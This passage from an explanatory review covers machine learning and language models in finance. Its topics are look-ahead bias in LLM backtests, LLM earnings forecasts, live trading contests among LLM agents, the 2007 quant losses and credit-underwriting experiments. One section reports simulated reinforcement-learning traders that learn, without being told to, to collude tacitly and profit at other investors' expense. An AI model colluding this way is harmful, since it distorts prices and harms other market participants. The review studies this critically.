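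A trading strategy based on the random forest's predictions appeared to earn 1.54% a month after adjusting for risk. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) attributes this profit to look-ahead bias, meaning that the model had used information from after the date of the forecast. Without that information, the profit disappears. The paper also finds that simple linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. These findings challenge the trading profits and the need for a complex model, but not the evidence that analysts are optimistic, which anyone can check against reported earnings.

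*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023), in its November 2025 version, finds that machine learning forecasts of earnings have almost no bias one year ahead but overreact strongly two years ahead, so a learned model may not be an unbiased benchmark. It attributes the overreaction to noisy data and to regularization, which shrinks a model's coefficients. A perfectly rational forecaster who used the best amount of shrinkage would also fail the usual tests for bias. After about 2013, when machine learning spread in the industry, analysts with technical training also moved sharply towards overreaction. If analysts adopt the models' methods, their errors will probably become more correlated with the models' errors, and combining the two sets of forecasts will help less.

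### Testing a model on years it remembers

Look-ahead bias is harder to avoid with a language model, which may remember from its training what the shares did next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a way to measure how much that memory contributes to a forecast. The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model whose training data ends in December 2023, as follows:

1. They gave the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. It could answer "unknown".
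2. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. The probabilities of "up" and "down" add up to a recall score K, which is near one when the model believes it remembers.
3. They separately asked the model to judge the news headline, which gave a forecast F.
4. They fitted the actual return to

return = a + b·F + g·K + d·F·K.

If d is positive, the forecasts predict better on days whose outcomes the model has memorized, which is a sign of contamination. For Kodak's jump in July 2020, the model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up" when given only the company's name and the date.

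In the years covered by the training data, when the model rated a headline one step more favorably, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. That difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation above average. In 2024, after the training data ends, recall fell almost to zero and no longer made a detectable difference. When the model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls to forecast their investment spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the forecast by about 12%.

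A positive d is good evidence of contamination, but a d of zero doesn't prove that a backtest is clean. Even if a model hasn't memorized a particular day, it may still have learned that technology companies did well that year.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Some hide company names and dates from the model, but models can still recall the answers. Others test a model only on data from after its training, which is the cleanest solution but leaves a short record for each new model. Others train a model only on text up to a given date. Kelly and Malamud, who argued for complex models of market returns, have trained a model this way with two colleagues, using a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) sorted by date. A fund could test this model cleanly, but with 4 billion parameters it is much weaker than the other models the fund could use today.

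Leaving failed companies out of a backtest also inflates a model's results, because the model can then choose only among companies that survived. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests using a framework called FINSABER, in which much of the excess return from language models disappeared once both problems were corrected. It also cites a survey in which 74% of practitioners considered existing tools for detecting such biases inadequate.

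### Language models as analysts

Small language models do not yet forecast earnings as well as professional analysts. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models 45,964 quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2001 and 2024. The models read the section where managers discuss results (median length about 6,500 words). They also received a summary of analysts' expectations and the company's financial ranking among others that filed on the same day.

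The models' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings per share were slightly more pessimistic than the typical analyst's. The best models had a smaller error than the median analyst in only about 40% to 43% of cases. Most of the filings date from years that the models' training text probably covers, but any memory of the results should have helped the models, so it can't explain why they did worse than the analysts. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and worked from a single prompt. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable, and we can't tell from this test how they would do.

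Wang and colleagues also asked the models to adjust the average analyst forecast instead of making their own. The share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the average error rose too. A fund that chose the method whose forecasts more often fell within that range would therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

In another task, the models scored each filing to predict how well the company's shares would do. Scores from Qwen3-32B, one of the better models, had a rank correlation of 0.076 with returns on the day investors could first react and 0.039 with returns on the following day. With correlations of that size, it would pick the better performer of two companies about 52.5% and 51.3% of the time. The following day's figure is closer to what an investor could use, because part of the first day's price change may come before the filing. Qwen3-32B and, on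 average, the other models did better with the financial rankings than with the text alone. Analysts' expectations gave no comparable benefit. Models trained specially in finance were not reliably better than general ones.

Language models can also give too much weight to the way a company describes itself. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements and independently varied the recent direction of the share price, the tone of a commentary that contained no information, and whether earnings beat analysts' expectations. In five of the six models, tone affected the forecast more than earnings did. Recent price changes also had a larger effect than earnings in five of the six. These models were very small, with at most 7.6 billion parameters, and some could barely tell which of two numbers was higher.

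The weakness matters because managers write the text that the models read. A human analyst who has heard a chief executive promise a recovery three years in a row knows how much to trust that promise. Larger models make fewer elementary mistakes, but *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in retrieval, interpretation and calculation in a live test. It concluded that reliable stock picks required structured prompts and human oversight.

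### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst and a language model often read the same filings and news. If both expect a retailer's sales to fall, the analyst may treat the model's forecast as independent confirmation, even if both forecasts are based on the same paragraph. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when the mistake does enough damage to make a model's help harmful. In their model, many small clues point towards the true value, and the person and the AI each see some of them. Let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let B be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone starts with, H the precision of the person's clues and M that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The expected squared errors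 are

- person alone: 1/(B + H)
- AI alone: 1/(B + M)
- person who uses the AI and ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λM/T², where T = B + H + M.

The AI always helps when λ is below one half, because more than half of what it contributes is new. When λ is above one half, the AI helps only if M is greater than (B + H)(2λ − 1). The table uses B = H = 1 and λ = 0.7.

| Precision of the AI (M) | Person alone | AI alone | Both, ignoring overlap | Both, allowing for overlap |
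|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

A person who ignores the overlap forecasts worse with a weak AI and better with an AI about as good as they are, while a better AI forecasts best alone. The range in which the two work best together is narrow here, from 0.8 to about 1.06, and it disappears when λ exceeds 0.75. A person who allowed for the overlap would forecast better with the AI in every row, and leaving them out would never improve the result.

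A stronger model does not necessarily reduce the overlap, because if it finds more clues in the same filings and news, the analyst will already know about the same share of them. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss. A fund could also have its software mark the points in a model's forecast that rest on documents the analyst has not read.

Being too sure does more damage than preferring the wrong forecaster. In the table's middle row, the person and the AI are equally good and the neglectful person rightly gives them equal weight, so all the extra error comes from moving too far from the background knowledge. The same is true in the earlier example of the retailer's shares. An analyst who assumes a correlation of zero, when it is really 0.5, gives their own forecast a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.32. This raises the typical error only from 9.3 points to 9.4,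 but the analyst believes it is 7.7. If the fund sizes its positions in inverse proportion to the variance of the error, it will hold about 50% too much.

Separate evidence can be very valuable when the event is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and independent flags from both raise it to 83%. The arithmetic would be the same for accounting fraud at one company in 1,000, given the same detection and error rates.

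These results are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research. They assume that the person knows how accurate the AI is, though few analysts do. They also assume that the person never learns about the overlap from experience, and their conclusion that AI alone eventually performs best depends on this assumption.

### A pilot on a prediction market

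A small experiment suggests that results depend heavily on how people use the model. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 students and other adults from Berkeley into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each had one of four language models. Each team discussed 10 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events in economics, business and international relations, and then each person gave their own probabilities. The events resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

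Ming scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25. She sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had worked.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
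| "Automators", who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had AI scored an average of 13.6, a little better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. The validators did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The cyborgs scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from another person's perspective. Among all AI users, general reasoning ability did not predict accuracy.

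The pilot is weak evidence that back-and-forth reasoning causes good forecasts. Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the nine cyborgs may simply have been better forecasters. Teammates also talked to each other, so the nine results are not fully independent. Some of the scores are also questionable. Ming excluded one participant for a score of −0.005, which points to an error in the data because an average of squares cannot be negative. The automators scored much worse than the models whose answers they supposedly adopted. Polymarket's prices are public, and anyone who copied them would have matched or slightly beaten the cyborgs' average.

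Participants did not have to be finance professionals, and the newest of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro, is now a generation behind. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one, with groups defined in advance and, where possible, people assigned to a way of working. It will also record when each person made a forecast relative to the market price, which matters because a question becomes easier as its deadline approaches.

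## Do portfolios do better when models choose the trades?

Funds whose models choose the trades have earned about as much as funds run by people, with some differences between markets and periods. That evidence covers thousands of funds, but it ends in 2017, before language models could trade. Language-model agents have lost money in most public trading tests since 2025. Those tests lasted weeks or months, which is usually too short to show whether the losses came from poor trading or bad luck.

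### From a forecast to a portfolio

A fund can lose money on a correct forecast if trading on it costs more than the forecast earns. The language model scores that Wang, Ji and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.039 with the following day's returns. Suppose a typical share moves 2% a day relative to the market. A company whose score is one standard deviation above average should then beat the market by about 0.039 × 2%, or 0.08%. If buying and selling cost 0.05% each, the fund spends 0.10% to earn 0.08%. It could trade only on the most extreme scores, but then it would make fewer bets and its returns would depend more on luck.

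A trader with a good forecast can still lose money by taking too large a position, even when trading is free. Suppose a bet gains 11% or loses 9% with equal probability. One win and one loss turn $100 into $101.01. With leverage of five, the same bet gains 55% or loses 45%, and one of each turns $100 into $85.25. Leverage raises the average gain per bet from 1% to 5%, but a trader who keeps betting this way will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

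The median leverage in the cryptocurrency futures fleet that Barton and colleagues studied was five. In 43% of the fleet's closed positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within 24 hours, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. A rule to exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing the largest losses. None of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried would have made the fleet profitable.

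A fund's lenders or its own risk limits can also force it to sell before a correct forecast comes true. Competitors who make the same forecast can move the price before the fund trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a study in which language models predicted the next day's returns from headlines, but less accurately as more people used such models.

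### Systematic and discretionary funds

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. machine*, compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They estimated each group's alpha, the return left after subtracting what a fund would have earned from its exposure to broad sources of return, such as the stock market. The sample had 9,137 funds, according to LeCompte in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*. Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, alpha after fees was 4.9% a year for systematic funds and 1.6% for discretionary ones. Among equity funds, it was 1.1% for systematic funds and 1.2% for discretionary ones.

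The macro figures are partly a comparison of different strategies. Many systematic macro funds follow price trends across dozens of futures markets, while a discretionary manager may make a few large bets on what central banks will do. A person following trends by hand might have earned much of the same alpha. The equity figures compare funds that do more similar work, and the difference in performance was negligible.

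Harvey and colleagues concluded that performance was similar overall and that investors had no empirical reason to avoid systematic funds. They had a stake in the question. According to the paper's title page, Rattray ran AHL (Man Group's systematic arm), another author worked there, and Harvey advised the group. Still, their equity result gives investors no reason to prefer a systematic fund either.

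*Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (CFA Institute, 2022) describes a study by Simona Abis that compared quantitative and discretionary mutual funds investing in US shares from 2000 to 2017. It reports that quantitative funds did better outside recessions and worse during them. Abis's explanation is that a model can study far more companies than a person can, but a person can more easily switch attention to the whole economy when conditions change. The finding about recessions is based on only two US recessions, which together lasted 26 of the period's 216 months.

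A study described by Such Science sorted hedge funds into four groups and found that those using AI and machine learning had the best average returns. "Combined" funds, with a medium level of both automation and human involvement, had the worst. In contrast, Cao and colleagues' combined forecasts beat those of analysts and of the model alone. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues used a tested formula to combine forecasts, while a fund can call itself combined if its manager overrides the model on a hunch. Poor returns may also lead funds to combine people and models, if managers who are losing money add a model or hire someone to overrule one.

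### What a fund's label leaves out

All of these studies depend on how they label funds. Harvey and colleagues searched fund descriptions for words such as "algorithm", and Abis trained a program to sort funds by their prospectuses. Chuang and Kuan (2019), in *Systematic and Discretionary Hedge Funds*, also trained a classifier. These methods rely on what funds tell investors, which may be out of date and includes little about who can override whom. Each fund also gets a single label, even when people and models share the work. At Man Numeric, people approve each signal, and some Citadel teams start from research by an AI version of themselves.

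Wrong labels make a real difference look smaller. If 20% of the funds in each group belong in the other, a true gap of 2 percentage points shows up as 1.2. The labels also do not separate learned models from rules a person wrote, and a systematic fund in 1996 could have followed a short list of trading rules. The two kinds of fund have since become harder to tell apart. Weinberg (2021), who ran hedge fund investments at APG Asset Management, a large pension investor, argued in *A Personal Perspective on the Future of Discretionary Asset Management* that they were converging.

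### Investors who took an automated adviser

Automated advice can help people even when it doesn't forecast well. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a tool at an Indian brokerage that built a portfolio around each client's holdings and preferences. Clients who had held too few stocks added more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks. In an earlier draft, D'Acunto and colleagues found that the gains went to people who had held fewer than five stocks, while the tool barely changed how diversified other clients were.

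Simple arithmetic predicts most of this pattern. Suppose each stock has a volatility of 40% and any two have a correlation of 0.3. The formula for averaging forecasts also applies here, so a portfolio of n equal holdings has a volatility of

40% × √(0.3 + 0.7/n).

That figure is 29% with three stocks and 24% with 15. Going from 12 stocks to 30 lowers it only from 24% to 23%.

The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, some common mistakes. D'Acunto and colleagues list the disposition effect (selling winners and keeping losers), chasing recent trends, and the rank effect (a tendency to trade the best and worst performers in one's portfolio).

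Clients chose whether to use the tool, and those who used it traded more and had more money invested. Some may have adopted it just as they decided to take investing more seriously. A person with three stocks also has more room to improve than a person with 20. The lower volatility is more convincing than the better returns, because holding more stocks reduces volatility whatever the client's motives.

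### Language models with trading accounts

Alpha Arena is a public contest run by Nof1, an AI startup. In the first season, in October and November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and the same market data to trade cryptocurrency futures. Nof1 explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it used real money because simulated trading can't reveal every problem in carrying out a trade.

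Two of the six models in the trading tournament made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. Its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 imply losses of 42% to 59%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports the same two winners but puts the other four models' losses at 31% to 63%.

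Later that year Nof1 entered eight models in four parallel contests on US technology stocks, again with $10,000 each. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models together lost about a third of the money in two weeks and that only six of the 32 accounts ended in profit. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.6% according to Sina, in a contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 in the same contest. Qwen3 Max had won the first season with 43 trades. If each of Qwen's trades in the later contest had involved a fifth of the account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, costs alone would have taken about 13% of the money.

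Other live tests also gave mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that one of nine models in DeepFund made money over 24 trading days in which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, and neither frequent trading nor greater risk reliably led to higher returns.

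In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 days. Each portfolio held either large US stocks or bets on Polymarket. Models that ranked high on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, did not necessarily trade better. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), results depended more on the agent's design, such as its memory and approach to risk, than on the language model it used.

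The most impressive return comes from a system whose language models were not running. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The system was designed around language-model analysts, but the account followed fixed fallback rules. It bought stocks with strong momentum in a rising market, and its worst fall from a peak was larger than the fund's. Jia and colleagues also replayed the period with language models setting the cash reserve, and the return was about the same as with a constant share of cash.

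### How much a few weeks can show

A strategy needs a true annual Sharpe ratio of at least 2/√T for its average return to reach two standard errors above zero within T years. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each test. The US stock market has had a ratio of about 0.5 since 1931.

| Test | Length | Result | Market benchmark | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days | 2 of 6 models in profit | None | 9.3 |
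| Alpha Arena, US technology stocks | 2 weeks | 6 of 32 accounts in profit | None reported | 10.2 |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | 1 of 9 models in profit | S&P 500: −6.9% | 6.5 |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | +9.9% to −15.1% | None reported | 5.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | 5½ months | +34.5% (fixed rules) | S&P 500 fund: +14.4% | 2.9 |

Almost no real strategy has a ratio of 6, so a model that wins after six weeks may have been lucky. Adding models to the comparison helps less than one might expect, because they all trade in the same market on the same days. It also makes a lucky winner more likely, as extra attempts do in a backtest. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas, and ThinkAdvisor reports that every arena had a profitable model but the median model made money in only two.

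Short tests are better at exposing reckless behavior, because researchers can count trades and measure leverage from the first day. For example, they can object to 1,418 trades in two weeks without waiting for a year of returns.

Wang replayed 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026 many times to make up for the shortage of live trading days. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period differed by only 8.7 points. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. The two models Wang tested without headlines earned as much as they had with them.

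Agents did no better when they traded around company earnings announcements. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), they mostly bought beforehand, so they earned what anyone would have earned by buying before every announcement. The smallest model bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements.

Stronger models may do better, but there is little evidence of it yet. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded market situations with three of the leading models of June 2026, including Claude Fable 5, and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. The replay cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with a Qwen model. Alpha Arena's next season, which is meant to allow web searches and longer reasoning, had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

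These tests may underestimate how well agents can trade, for two reasons. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor that agents in arenas lack proprietary research and trade at worse prices than a fund would, so the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that anyone whose agents start to make money will keep quiet about it. If he is right, public tests will underestimate the best agents. This makes private results uncertain, but doesn't show that they are good.

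### August 2007

A model that does well alone can do badly when many others hold the same portfolio. In the week of August 6, 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses, although the overall stock market moved fairly little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT simulated a simple strategy of the same general type because they could not see the funds' positions. Each day, the strategy buys the stocks that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best.

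| Date | Return | Return with $4 bought and $4 sold short per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| August 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| August 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| August 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund with that leverage that sold everything on Thursday evening had lost 25% of its capital, while one that held on until Friday evening was down 7%. Both had used the same forecasts, but only the second fund's lenders and risk managers let it wait.

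Khandani and Lo think one large fund or bank desk began to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds then hit their loss limits and sold too. When the selling stopped, prices recovered.

Competition had also made the funds more fragile. Before costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo infer that as more funds used the strategy, they borrowed more to keep their returns up, so a small price move could do more damage. Selling alone was enough to damage the funds, even if they did not react to one another's opinions as happens in the resonance that Beunza and Stark describe.

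The explanation fits the sudden losses and the rebound, but Khandani and Lo call it a hypothesis, and they inferred the first sale from its effects. They also say it was incidental that the strategies were quantitative. Discretionary managers with the same shares and debts could have caused the same chain of sales. The events of August 2007 are therefore evidence about similar portfolios and leverage, and they are relevant to learned models only if those models make portfolios more alike.

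Agents in one large group behaved very similarly. Barton and colleagues recorded 3,454 active accounts that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens in early 2026. All the accounts used the same Qwen model but had instructions from different owners. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Over three weeks, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes of each other on 3,878 occasions. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

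Part of that increase may come from the contest's rules, which periodically removed the weakest token, leaving fewer to choose from. The accounts also saw the same few tokens, and human owners chasing the same rumor might have bought the same tokens just as fast. A fund manager can choose from thousands of shares and usually gives the model private data. But some of that variety would be lost if many funds bought the same model and data from one supplier.

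### Traders that learn to collude

Similar models can also produce steady profits at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few traders know something about what an asset is worth. Each trader uses reinforcement learning, trying orders of different sizes and gradually favoring those that have paid well. Although the traders cannot communicate and nobody programs them to cooperate, they learn to trade less than traders who compete would, and they earn more.

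A simplified example shows why traders can earn more by holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| What the traders do | Shares bought by A and B | Profit per share | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $4.00 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
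| A breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $4.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Both investors do better when they both hold back, but each could earn more in a single round by buying 450 shares. When they hold back, the price rises by $6 instead of $8, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth.

The simulated traders reach this outcome in two ways. When few other people's orders disturb the price, traders can tell from it that a rival has bought too much, and they learn to respond with a spell of aggressive buying that makes the rival's move unprofitable. When the price is too noisy for that, a flaw in how they all learn has a similar effect. If a large order happens to meet bad luck, the program rates large orders as poor and stops trying them, so it never corrects the mistake. If a large order meets good luck, the program keeps using it until further results correct the average.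 Mistakes that favor caution therefore accumulate, and all the traders become cautious.

Real markets differ from the simulation in ways that should make collusion harder. The simulated traders practice for an enormous number of rounds under fixed conditions, but a fund that experimented for that long with real money would go out of business before it learned to collude. New competitors can also enter a real market. If a third trader with the same information joined the two who hold back in the example, it would earn $900 by buying 300 shares, and the others' profits would fall from $1,800 to $900 each. Collusion is therefore most plausible where only a few firms have the information.

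A model's behavior also depends on how it was trained. A model that learns from past prices can't learn to punish rivals, because the prices in a backtest don't react to its orders. It can still become too cautious if its results are noisy and it gives up too early on orders that did badly. Funds with similar training methods could share that flaw, but most firms test their models on large amounts of past data, which would correct many of these early misjudgments. Many of the language-model agents in the live tests had the opposite fault and traded too much.

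## When does a loan officer improve on the model's recommendation?

A loan officer is most likely to improve on a model's recommendation after learning something relevant that the model could not have known. Officers tend to do worse than a model when a case depends on many numbers, or when their pay depends on how many loans they make. Lending gives the clearest evidence on overrides because loans end in repayment or default, which researchers can count. Several lenders have also randomly assigned who or what handled an application. The evidence is incomplete because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

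### The missing outcomes

When an officer makes the final decision, an application can end in four ways.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |
| Model recommends refusal | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |

An officer who refuses an applicant the model recommended may have prevented a loss or turned away a good customer, and the lender's records look the same in both cases.

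When officers approve applicants the model would refuse, a low default rate doesn't prove that they can identify the better borrowers. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of default and recommends refusing them all. Officers interview them and approve 300, of whom 10% default. The records of those loans fit two explanations. If the model was right about the group as a whole, 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, including about 24% of the 700 the officers refused, so the interviews did separate better borrowers from worse ones. But if the model was too pessimistic and the true rate was 10% for everyone, choosing 300 applicants at random would have worked as well.

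A lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. At the bank in the earlier example, a loan to an applicant with a 20% default probability loses an expected 4 cents on the dollar, so a test with 500 such loans of $5,000 each would cost about $100,000. Most available studies use cheaper designs.

### An automated underwriter against human ones

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes the largest experiment, which compared human underwriters with an automated system that replaced them. From 2013, a large American lender that buys car loans from dealers randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or to the system. The system's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than the underwriters' loans.

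The profit and default differences above are relative. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues report a profit of 26.4% on the loans that people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points more on the system's loans. The system's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which, combined with the relative difference, implies that nearly a quarter of the human underwriters' loans defaulted. The system also charged interest rates 0.44 points higher on average, but higher rates alone would not explain why its borrowers defaulted less.

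People did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans, but their results became much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the system's stayed fairly steady. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by the expected error in predicting whether a loan would default. In this experiment, people did worst relative to the system on difficult loans, the kind many lenders refer to a person.

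Human underwriters also did badly near one of the lender's limits. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value, they needed an exception and had to charge a higher interest rate. They could avoid this by approving a loan just under the limit. Among loans just below 125%, the system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters'.

The underwriters' pay may explain some of this. In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Dealers take bids from several lenders, so an underwriter who offers a lower rate is more likely to win the loan. Suppose a lower rate raises the chance of winning from 10% to 12% but cuts the lender's profit on the loan from $3,000 to $2,400. The underwriter's expected fee rises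 from $4.10 to $4.92, while the lender's expected profit falls from $300 to $288. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, underwriters' poor results on them may have as much to do with pay as with ability.

About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, or 7%. Random assignment made the two groups of applicants alike, but the underwriters and the system may have bid for and won different loans, so the borrowers may not have been alike. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which method made more profitable loans, but weaker evidence about which would better judge the same borrower. It also didn't test overrides, because the system replaced underwriters instead of advising them.

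### Lending during the pandemic

Jansen and colleagues' results come from stable economic conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined American car loans after COVID-19 arrived. The finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen used automated approval more often for applicants above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the share of automated approvals jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise similar, so Khoei could compare their default rates to estimate the effect of automation.

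One study found no significant difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic. Among loans made after the pandemic began, automated underwriting raised the chance of default within three years by an estimated 14.3 percentage points compared with human underwriting.

The estimated effect of 14.3 percentage points is hard to believe, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. In the pandemic period, passing a cutoff raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 5.5 points. The estimate is the gap in default rates, roughly 0.8 points, divided by that small increase, so any error in measuring the gap grows about eighteenfold.

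The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Khoei also compared whole lenders and found that loans from fully automated lenders got worse relative to loans from lenders that used both methods. The decline was greatest among borrowers with lower incomes, lower credit scores or larger loans relative to the car's value. Human underwriters responded to the crisis by lending less and for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they anticipated layoffs in affected industries and discounted credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to people, because they had too few underwriters and could not hire quickly.

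### How officers read the numbers

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated what officers did with hard information from what they learned in other ways. A large Chinese small-business lender gave him all the recorded figures its officers had seen. The officers could also telephone applicants before deciding. His method had three main steps:

1. Train a model to predict repayment from the recorded figures alone.
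2. Use its predictions to give larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay, and calculate the lender's profit on loans the model had not seen in training.
3. Train another model for each officer to imitate that officer's decisions from the same figures. Whatever the imitation could not explain was Liu's measure of soft information.

The reallocation in the second step raised profit by at least 38% in a calculation, not a trial, so the result depends on how well Liu estimated what borrowers would do with larger or smaller loans. The calculation doesn't require a guess about refused applicants, because the reallocation changes the size of loans and not who receives one.

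In the repayment model, 147 variables were useful. Officers used between 25 and 56, and mostly combined them by simple addition. When they saw a striking figure, such as a very bad number in the accounts, they reduced the loan by more than the risk justified. Such figures appeared for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not. If 10% of all borrowers default, seeing one should raise the estimated chance of default to 16.5%.

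Officers sought more information when a figure stood out. A sudden jump in cash flow might come from a growing business or a single unusual payment, and an officer can call to find out which. Liu's measure of soft information strongly predicted how loans turned out, so the officers were learning something useful.

Liu then trained a model only on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information. This model gave more weight to recorded figures that partly reflected what those officers had learned, and it made better decisions than either officers or the original model.

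### A slider for half the lenders

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether people improve on a model when they have more freedom to change its output. The lenders were 428 suppliers that gave trade credit, which lets customers receive goods and pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider for moving the recommended line up or down, and told them to use their expertise and private information.

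Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the model recommended, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers who had the slider. These suppliers moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and their average increase for a customer was much larger than their average cut.

The customers of suppliers with the slider later paid better and had better credit scores. But the improvement came entirely from private companies that had neither public accounts nor social media profiles. The extra discretion from the slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media profiles.

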